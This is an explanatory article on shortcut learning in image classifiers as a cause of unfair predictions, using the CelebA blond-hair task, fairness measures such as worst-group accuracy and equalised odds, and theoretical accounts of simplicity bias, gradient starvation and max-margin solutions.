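# Shortcut learning from simple features as a cause of unfair classifiers

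## What shortcuts are and how unfairness in a classifier is measured

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, rather than on what its makers meant it to recognise. Such a model can score very well on average, but it makes mistakes in cases where the feature and the right answer don't occur together. When those cases are mostly people of one gender, age or skin colour, the mistakes result in unequal treatment.

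### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "blond" or "not blond" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are long formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A feature is any property of the input that the network can compute and use, such as a light patch above a forehead or the grass behind a cow. The network learns its features, without anyone writing them in by hand, by training on examples whose correct class, or label, people have already supplied.

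Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. With two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the network's score for input x, positive for one class and negative for the other. The usual loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The product y·f(x) is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and its size grows with the network's confidence. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and the loss is never exactly zero, even for a correct answer.

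Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. It works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on small random batches of examples. Standard training (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation) applies gradient descent to the plain average over all n training examples:

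(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Nothing in this expression refers to who is in the picture. The same average can also be written group by group, as Σ (n_g/n)·L_g, where n_g is the number of examples in group g and L_g is the average loss on them. A group therefore counts in training in exact proportion to its share of the data.

### Shortcuts and core features

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had described under many different names. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia well in scans from the hospitals it had trained on but poorly in scans from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia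 because rates differed between hospitals.

The simplest demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues uses drawings of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new drawings with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned to classify by location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training drawings perfectly, so the network could not have learned from them which rule people intended. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

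Here, "shortcut" refers to the feature behind the rule. This feature predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere, and it is not what the task is about. The core feature is what the task is about, and it predicts the label everywhere. Conflicting examples are those in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, like the cow on the beach.

Geirhos and colleagues count unfair decisions among the consequences of shortcut learning. Amazon built a hiring tool from past human decisions, and it came to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. They add that only some problems of algorithmic fairness come from shortcut learning.

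### The blond-hair task

The standard test case is CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces from the internet with 40 labels for each, which paid annotators assigned, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned it into a fairness problem by training networks to recognise blond hair and then checking the results separately for men and women. "Gender" here means an annotator's judgement of a photograph. Hair colour is the core feature, and the visible signs of gender are the shortcut. The training set has 162,770 images, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the count for each cell:

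| Training images | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Share blond | 24.2% | 2.0% | 14.9% |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the images.

A model can use gender as a shortcut by answering "not blond" for every man. If it reads hair colour perfectly on women, it makes only 1,387 mistakes in 162,770 images, so its average accuracy is 99.1%, but its accuracy on blond men is zero. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) similarly describes standard training as making "male" a cue for "not blond". Applying gender in both directions, with the rule "women are blond and men are not", works far less well. That rule is right for 22,880 blond women and 66,874 men who are not blond, or 55% of the images, while answering "not blond" every time is right for 85%.

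Real networks rely only partly on the shortcut. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, it reached 94.8% average accuracy on the test images but 41.1% on blond men, the worst of the four cells. The same network classified at least 99.9% of every cell correctly in the training set, so the small weight of blond men in the average loss does not fully explain its poor accuracy on new images of them.

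Unlike location in the drawings of stars and moons, which fitted the labels perfectly, gender fits the blond labels badly, while hair colour fits them almost by definition. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, treat hair colour as determining the label completely, so that a network could reduce its loss to zero without using gender. This is slightly idealised. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which still uses the blond-hair task, warns that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and partly wrong.

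Networks can learn the gender shortcut. *Attention IoU* (2025) compared how well networks predict all 40 attributes, and "Male" ranked second, behind eyeglasses, with a normalised average precision of 0.994 out of 1. This score was measured at the end of training, so it doesn't show how early the network learns gender.

### Measuring the damage

*Just Train Twice* (2021) reports a standard network's test accuracy in each cell, which is enough to calculate the measures that most studies use. The bottom row of this table combines the cells, weighting each by its share of the training set.

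| Test accuracy | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 89.1% | 47.2% | +41.9 points |
| Not blond | 95.1% | 99.3% | −4.2 points |
| All | 93.6% | 98.2% | −4.6 points |

The accuracy gap is the difference in test accuracy between two groups. The classifier is 4.6 points more accurate for men than for women, even though it gets more than half of all blond men wrong. Almost none of the men are blond, and the shortcut gives the right answer for the rest. The accuracy gap alone would therefore suggest only that the classifier is somewhat unfair to women.

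Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. In this research, the groups are usually the four combinations of label and gender. Worst-group accuracy here is 47.2%. The measure reveals the failure immediately, but only if someone has already divided the data by the relevant attributes.

Equalised odds, also known as separation, compares groups among people who have the same true label. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it as the condition that the prediction Ŷ and the group A are independent once the true label Y is given:

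P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With "blond" coded as 1, the condition for y = 1 requires the network to classify equal shares of blond women and blond men as blond. It does so for 89.1% of the women and 47.2% of the men. For y = 0, the network must misclassify equal shares of non-blond women and non-blond men as blond. It misclassifies 4.9% of these women and 0.7% of these men. Both differences are what one would expect from a model that uses a male face as evidence against blond hair.

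The worst-cell figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests. In a second experiment, Sagawa and colleagues measured 47.8% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which implies a test cell of only about 180 men. The figure depends even more on how the model is trained and whether anyone checks accuracy by group when choosing the final model. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings, chose among them by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, and got 79.7% from standard training with no repair method.

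Calibration by group is another criterion, and it conflicts with equalised odds. A model meets it if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, for example, about 30% are positive. Its average score for each group must then match that group's rate of positives, which in CelebA is 24% for women and 2% for men. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, recall the known result that when these rates differ, such a model cannot also give positives the same average score in both groups and negatives the same average score in both groups, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. They add that standard training tends to produce calibration by group even when nothing enforces it. They consider this another aspect of the shortcut, since the model carries over a different starting assumption for each group.

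Equal accuracy does not show which kind of mistake each group suffers, how much a mistake harms the person concerned, or whether anyone should be making the prediction at all. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) discusses equal accuracy alongside rival criteria such as statistical parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions.

### Three sources of an accuracy gap

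A shortcut requires a link between group and label. In CelebA, for example, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men are. A gap between groups can also arise because one group is smaller, which gives the network less to learn from. These two conditions often occur together, but they are distinct. Men are the smaller group in CelebA, at 42% of the images, yet the shortcut of labelling men as not blond is correct for 98% of them. The scarce combination of group and label is blond men, whom blond women outnumber by more than sixteen to one.

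Rarity can lower a classifier's accuracy even on examples that fit the shortcut. Blond women fit the correlation between gender and hair color, yet the network is less accurate on them (89.1%) than on either group without blond hair. *Just Train Twice* suggests that this happens because the blond label is rare, at 15% of the training images. If so, the low accuracy on blond men is also partly due to the label's rarity, and not only to gender.

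The remaining source is difficulty, which means that one group may be harder for the model than another. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) isolated difficulty by giving two groups the same number of examples and the same mix of labels. This ruled out group size and a link between group and label as causes, but they still found a gap. They stress that difficulty depends on both the data and the model, since a group that is hard for one network may not be hard for another.

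The effects of the link, group size and difficulty are hard to separate in real data. Cutting every CelebA cell down to 1,387 images removes the link and the difference in size at once, but discards almost 97% of the training set. A gap that remains after balancing also does not prove a difference in difficulty. Bell and Sagun cite earlier work that attributed such gaps to unlabelled shortcuts, and balancing by gender does not remove a link with, say, lighting or make-up.

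### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has at least three senses in this literature, and writers often switch between them within an argument. In the social or moral sense, bias is unfair discrimination, in which a system denies people a good or burdens them on unreasonable grounds. In the statistical sense, it is a systematic deviation, as when a sample differs from the population it represents, and implies no blame. CelebA would be biased in this sense if a classifier trained on it were to be used in a country where many more than 2% of men are blond. The third sense is a learner's preference, or inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as the set of assumptions that determine which solutions a model can learn and how readily. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple patterns first and often to keep relying on them, is an inductive bias.

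Such a preference is not unfair in itself, but it can have unfair results. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example that involves no machine learning. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then were late hiring teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks after the rest, and the pupils whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but here it acted as a proxy for ethnicity. Correcting the data would not have fixed the problem, because the pupils' names were already accurate.

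Researchers disagree about whether the data or the training is at fault when a classifier is biased. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote in 2020 that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and Stinson reports that many AI researchers agree. Puli and colleagues argue that the CelebA images already contain everything a network needs to ignore gender, so the network's reliance on gender must come from the kind of solution that standard training favors.

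## Why networks learn some features before others

A model with only two parameters is enough to show how standard training can favour the less reliable of two features, at least for a while.

### One step of gradient descent

Let the label y be +1 or −1, each half of the time, and give every example two features. The core feature equals y. The shortcut equals 3z, where z is also +1 or −1 and matches y in 90% of cases. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

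f(x) = w_core·y + w_short·3z

Both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))², which keeps the arithmetic shorter than the logarithmic loss would.

With this loss, gradient descent changes each weight by a step size η times the average of the feature multiplied by the error, y − f(x). The first prediction is zero for every example, so the error is y. For the core feature, the average is y·y = 1. For the shortcut, it is the average of 3z·y. The product z·y is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so it averages 0.8, and the shortcut's average is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. After one step, the weight is η on the core feature and 2.4η on the shortcut.

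The prediction multiplies each weight by its feature again, so the core feature adds η·y and the shortcut adds 2.4η·3z = 7.2η·z. The factor of 3 appears twice, once in the gradient and once in the prediction, so the shortcut contributes 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 times as much as the core feature.

In 90% of examples, the two contributions have the same sign and the prediction is correct. In the other 10%, the conflicting examples, z = −y, so the prediction is η·y − 7.2η·y = −6.2η·y, which has the wrong sign. The model now gets every conflicting example wrong, even though one of its two inputs is the correct label.

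Further steps undo this slowly. With unlimited data and a step size of 0.01, the contributions develop as follows:

| Steps | Core feature | Shortcut | Margin on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 35 | 0.17 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| 90 | 0.31 | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 | +0.94 |

The shortcut peaks at step 35, and the model gets the conflicting examples wrong for 158 steps. The core feature catches up slowly because its weight grows only while error remains, and the shortcut has already removed most of the error on the other 90% of examples.

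At the end point, the model does not use the shortcut, because only weights of 1 and 0 predict y exactly. Real networks often still rely on shortcuts when training ends, so they must differ from this model in some way that matters. For example, they train on finite data and are not linear.

### Predictivity and availability

If the shortcut equalled z instead of 3z, then after the first step it would contribute 0.8 and the core feature 1, so the model would already classify every example correctly. The shortcut would be exactly as reliable as before, so the difference is due only to its size.

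*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, which is 90% for the shortcut above. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A feature can be more available because it is larger or repeated, as with the factor of 3, or because extracting it from the raw input takes less computation.

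To vary the two independently, they generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They scaled each number, spread it over 100 input dimensions and added the results together. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut between 50% and 90%. Networks trained on 3,200 examples and classified a grid of 900 test points covering all combinations of the two features.

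Because the core feature does not perfectly predict the label here, even a statistically optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did. On this scale, 0 means no excess reliance and 1 is the maximum.

When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. In one set of runs, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the core feature, the excess reliance on the shortcut grew with network depth.

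Linear models showed little of this bias. This fits the worked example, where a linear model relies on the shortcut at first but no longer does by the end of training. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), was enough to produce the bias.

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks. It describes each feature by its scale, a, and the distance of its class averages from zero, μ, which rises with predictivity. A linear network is unbiased whatever the features' scales. In a ReLU network, the more available feature gets extra influence whenever it also has the larger product a·μ. If two features are right 90% and 85% of the time, the less predictive one needs a scale only about 1.24 times the other's to gain this influence. The derivation relies on several approximations and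 gives the direction of the bias, but not its size in a real network.

The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied on the colour of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They also tested Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. The result was similar for CelebA faces when the task was to predict the label "Attractive" and smiling was the other feature.

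From these results alone, they concluded that the background is more available than the bird. That inference is weak because it infers availability from the same behaviour that availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiment is better evidence. They enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour, and each change made the networks rely more on the bird.

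### When every cue is equally good

Another way to isolate networks' tendency to learn certain features is to make all the features perfectly predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several features always change together. For example, if every training image is either a small red square labelled 1 or a large blue ellipse labelled 2, a network can classify them all correctly by size, colour or shape alone. The test images combine the features differently, so a network that labels a small blue square 2 must have relied on colour.

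The first images were simple shapes that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three classes. Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer ten times each. All three relied on colour by far the most, and their test answers matched it nearly 100% of the time. The feed-forward network's and vision transformer's answers matched each other cue about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The ResNet-20 also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation.

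The face experiments used UTKFace, a set of 33,488 images labelled for age, gender and ethnicity. Each attribute had two classes and perfectly predicted the training label. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no attribute dominated as colour had. When ethnicity was left out, the networks relied most on gender.

None of the three attributes fully explained how the networks reached 100% accuracy on faces like those in training, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected a further cue that nobody had labelled. The order may also depend partly on how they defined the classes. Splitting a continuous quantity like age into two bands can put very similar faces in different classes, which would make age a hard cue for any network.

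Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A rule such as "red means 1" has a short description, while a rule about orientation has a long one. Earlier theoretical work had found that if someone fills a network with random parameters, the chance of getting a particular function f shrinks exponentially with its complexity K(f), with an upper bound of roughly

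P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible parameters, and training is more likely to end at one of them.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried learned orientation to that standard, so it needed more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order in which the ResNet-20 relied on the cues.

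Researchers tested how much of the parameter space each solution occupies. They disturbed the parameters of a network that followed one cue by a measured amount, then retrained it on the ambiguous data. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had followed orientation shifted to colour. For faces, solutions based on ethnicity withstood the largest disturbances, followed by those based on gender and age.

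Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for the shape images. By analogy with the coloured shapes, they suggest that networks use skin colour in the faces. The analogy is plausible, but they did not measure how complex ethnicity, gender and age are, so the face experiment shows the order in which networks learn these features but does not establish its cause.

### From built datasets to a proof

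Researchers first valued simplicity bias as a reason networks with millions of parameters generalise well instead of memorising their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the same tendency can make networks fragile.

A feature's complexity can be measured by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

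Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, and the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the banded features in the test data did not change the networks' accuracy, while scrambling the simple feature reduced it to chance. This held even with 249 banded features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones, which shows that the banded features were not too hard to learn.

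They then made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each banded feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the noisy feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data. Here simplicity bias also lowered accuracy on ordinary cases, which the usual account of shortcuts does not predict.

The image version of the experiment stacked two pictures, always pairing a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks classified the pairs by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle pictures.

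*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) has made that result less clear-cut. It returned to the same task with a spectral analysis, which ranks a network's components and treats the top-ranked ones as its most important features. The analysis showed that networks generally do respond to the vehicles, so a network may learn something about a feature even when its answers don't depend on it.

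Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result, but only for a short training run on a feature with three bands. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) gave a more complete proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analysed a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained together on the logistic loss, as they would be in practice.

The core feature in the model is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two inputs. Every input is +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two differ and −1 if they match. Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own, since each agrees with it exactly half the time. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

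Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut quickly align with its output weights and then grow exponentially. The XOR feature also grows in proportion to its current size, but it starts far behind. Its training signal is weaker by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs, so with 100 inputs the shortcut has roughly a tenfold advantage. Soon the sign of the prediction depends only on the shortcut.

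Early in training, the network becomes confident about the ordinary examples, and their gradients become tiny. The shortcut then grows more slowly, but the XOR feature, which depends on the same gradients, almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that after as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d increases.

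The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to approach zero as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. If the share stays fixed, the shortcut eventually becomes so strong that large losses on conflicting examples weaken it. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. The neurons then split into two groups, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the network never completely lost the shortcut.

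How long this takes depends heavily on λ. In a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the XOR feature grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

The core feature catches up at a rate of 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so it takes more than four times as long in the second case. This has not yet been proved for a full network.

### How the amount of data changes which feature wins

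The XOR analysis describes what happens over the course of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask instead which feature a network will rely on after training on N examples. They treat learning as a way of compressing the labels. Someone who wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible can send a predictive model first, followed by whatever corrections the model needs. The total cost is

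L(p) + N·c(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model p, and c(p) is the average number of bits per label that remain after using it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe and a core model takes 1,000. The shortcut is right 90% of the time, so each label still takes about 0.47 bits to encode, while the core model needs none. The core model's description is 900 bits longer but saves 0.47 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total message only after about 1,900 examples.

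Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. For each type of feature, they used networks that could learn only from that feature to estimate the dataset size at which the preferred feature should change. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes to find where the switch happened. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings.

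The account also predicts that more data can make a network rely on a shortcut. In a second experiment, the images carried small watermarks that identified their source, which helped predict the label. The watermarks were more informative than the digit's shape but took longer to learn. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. Collecting more examples from the same sources therefore helps a network avoid simple shortcuts but can also lead it to learn complicated ones.

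The theory assumes that each candidate model uses one kind of feature and ignores the rest. Real networks combine features, and in these experiments they shifted gradually from one kind to another, although the theory predicts a sudden switch.

### Is "simple" a property of the data?

Saying that networks learn simple features first explains nothing if "simple" only means "whatever networks learn first". *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the definitions in the literature as "several inequivalent notions of simplicity".

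Researchers can count the straight pieces of a boundary without reference to any network when they have built the data for that purpose, but nobody can count the pieces that separate faces by age. Even Shah and colleagues did not count them for the cars and trucks, but treated vehicles as the complex feature by analogy with their bands. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on such artificial datasets to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias all depend on carefully controlled datasets.

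Anyone can compute the frequencies in an image, but which ones a classifier learns first depends on the other classes in the data. Every image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes of brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Networks that learn to predict a continuous quantity tend to fit the low frequencies first. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether classifiers do the same. It used four sets of artificial images, and in each set one class had only a single band of frequencies, from the lowest band in the first set to the highest in the fourth. The networks learned that class first in all four sets, because its band was distinctive compared with the other classes.

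*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found that simple image networks first use amplitude (how strong each wave in the image is) and only later phase (how the waves line up to form edges). Even this order depends on the data. Natural images have much more strength in the low frequencies, which can greatly speed up the learning of phase even when that extra strength does not help tell the classes apart.

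Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the rule itself, but it cannot be computed. Scimeca and colleagues instead used the size of the smallest ResNet-20 that can learn the cue, which makes the measure depend on a network. Marty and colleagues openly accept this kind of dependence. They call a model simple if a given learning method can learn it from few examples, and they note that this depends on what the method already has built in.

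The training method also affects which features a network learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other models. Gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the gradient is strongest, while Muon evens out the strengths before each step. As a result, in simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, whereas a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

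Dragutinović and colleagues trained the same kind of network with gradient descent and with Muon on images of handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel and the digit disagreed, the network trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the network trained by gradient descent became the one more likely to follow the pixel. Brightness had the same role as the factor of 3 in the worked example.

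The share of parameter space that each solution takes up cannot fully explain which feature dominates, because changing the training method can change the outcome. However, *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes simplicity bias found even in networks with random weights, and attributes it to the design of the network instead of the training. Network design and training both seem to contribute.

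No current definition of "simple" is both independent of the model and able to predict what networks will learn from real images. But the concept need not be circular. Scimeca and colleagues measured how hard each shape cue was on its own, and Marty and colleagues did the same for colour, digits and watermarks. Both groups did this before comparing the results with what networks did when the cues appeared together, so their predictions could have failed. No such measurement exists for ethnicity, gender and age in UTKFace, so calling ethnicity the "simple" attribute only restates the order in which the networks relied on them. Testing the claim would mean training the same network, with the same method, on each attribute alone.

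## Why a shortcut survives to the end of training

Learning a shortcut first would do little lasting harm if further training replaced it with the core feature, as happens in the two-parameter example. But the shortcut survived on CelebA, where the ResNet-50 fitted almost every training image and still got most new images of blond men wrong. One explanation is that the learning signal runs out before the network has learned the core feature. Another is that many solutions fit the training images perfectly, and gradient descent ends at one that uses the shortcut.

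### How the learning signal runs out

During training, each example pulls on the parameters with a strength that depends on the slope of its loss. For the logistic loss at margin m, the size of that slope is

1 / (1 + exp(m))

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an example's margin has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. If the shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5, that example has almost no further effect on any weight, including the weights that could have encoded the core feature.

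*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature shrinks the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

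In one experiment, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was close to zero, although the boundary ran very close to some of the points. Training for longer, changing the network's design and adding several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

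For the theory, Pezeshki and colleagues assumed a very wide network. The parameters of such a network barely move during training, so its output is almost a linear function of them. A fixed table of similarities between examples, called the neural tangent kernel, then determines how the network learns. The data split into separate directions, which serve as the features. Each has a strength s, and the network has a response z to each. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

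dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2. They proved this inequality for two features that overlap slightly in the examples where they appear, when feature 1 is the stronger. The result gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

In a thought experiment from earlier work, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that learns to read the arrows has no loss left to reduce, so further training on the book won't teach it chess, even though the book contains all the information it would need.

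Unlike the red arrow, which is never wrong, a gender shortcut is wrong for every blond man. Suppose a network uses only a shortcut that is right for 900 of 1,000 examples. Its loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, on the 900 and −2.2 on the other 100. Each of the 900 then pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.1 and each of the 100 with a strength of 0.9, so each group pulls with a total strength of 90. These totals cancel on the shortcut's weight but add up to 180 on the core feature's weight, compared with 500 at the start of training, so 36% of the pull remains. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, 4% remains. In both cases the network keeps learning the core feature, but more slowly.

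Once the shortcut has reduced the loss on ordinary examples as far as it can, the examples that conflict with it supply a growing share of the gradient. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) concludes that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias. Gradient starvation alone therefore explains only a delay in learning the core feature. For an imperfect shortcut to survive to the end of training, something other than the core feature must reduce the loss on the conflicting examples.

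*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) attributes the survival of shortcuts to memorisation. In its experiments, the shortcut was easier to learn than the core feature, and the model always learned it first. When the examples had no other distinguishing features, the model later switched to the core feature and did well on new examples where the shortcut conflicted with the correct label. When each example also had its own random features, the model used those to fit the conflicting training examples, so it could fit the training data without learning the core feature.

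### Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues built a data model with these ingredients that is simple enough for a proof. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The core feature is the label y. The shortcut z equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise, and the factor B scales it up. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise unrelated to the label.

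A linear model with B = 10 and d = 300, trained on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss, classified all the training data correctly. After 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was still under 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Its training loss was about a billionth, so the low accuracy was not due to stopping too soon. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut pointed to the correct label, and on about 30% of those where it pointed to the wrong one.

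These two accuracies indicate roughly how much the model relied on each feature. If it had used only the shortcut and noise, they would have added up to 100%, at 90% and 10%. Accuracy on the conflicting examples was higher than 10%, so the model must have given the core feature some positive weight. Converting the accuracies back through the normal distribution shows that the shortcut contributed a little over twice as much to each prediction as the core feature did.

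The explanation begins with what happens after a linear model has classified every training example correctly. Doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights go on growing. What settles down is their proportions. By a known result, these approach the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

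minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Training favors a small sum of squared weights. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum is 1. A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 on it, because B = 10, and this adds only 0.01 to the sum. The shortcut gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 but the k conflicting examples a margin of −1, so other weights must add 2 to the margin of each conflicting example.

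Noise can supply it. Let the weights on the noise be the sum of the conflicting examples' own noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and scale this sum by a number γ:

w_noise = γ · Σ yᵢδᵢ (over the conflicting examples)

For each of these training examples, the noise vector matches its own copy in the sum, which adds about γ·d to the margin. An ordinary example has no copy there, so the positive and negative terms in its product with the sum mostly cancel, leaving a value that is typically about γ·√(kd) in size. Setting γ to 2/d gives the conflicting examples the extra margin of 2 they need and adds about 4k/d to the squared norm of the weights. With 10 conflicting examples and 300 dimensions, using the shortcut and the noise together requires a squared norm of about 0.14, a seventh of what the core feature requires. A new conflicting example has no copy in the sum either, so the model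 misclassifies it.

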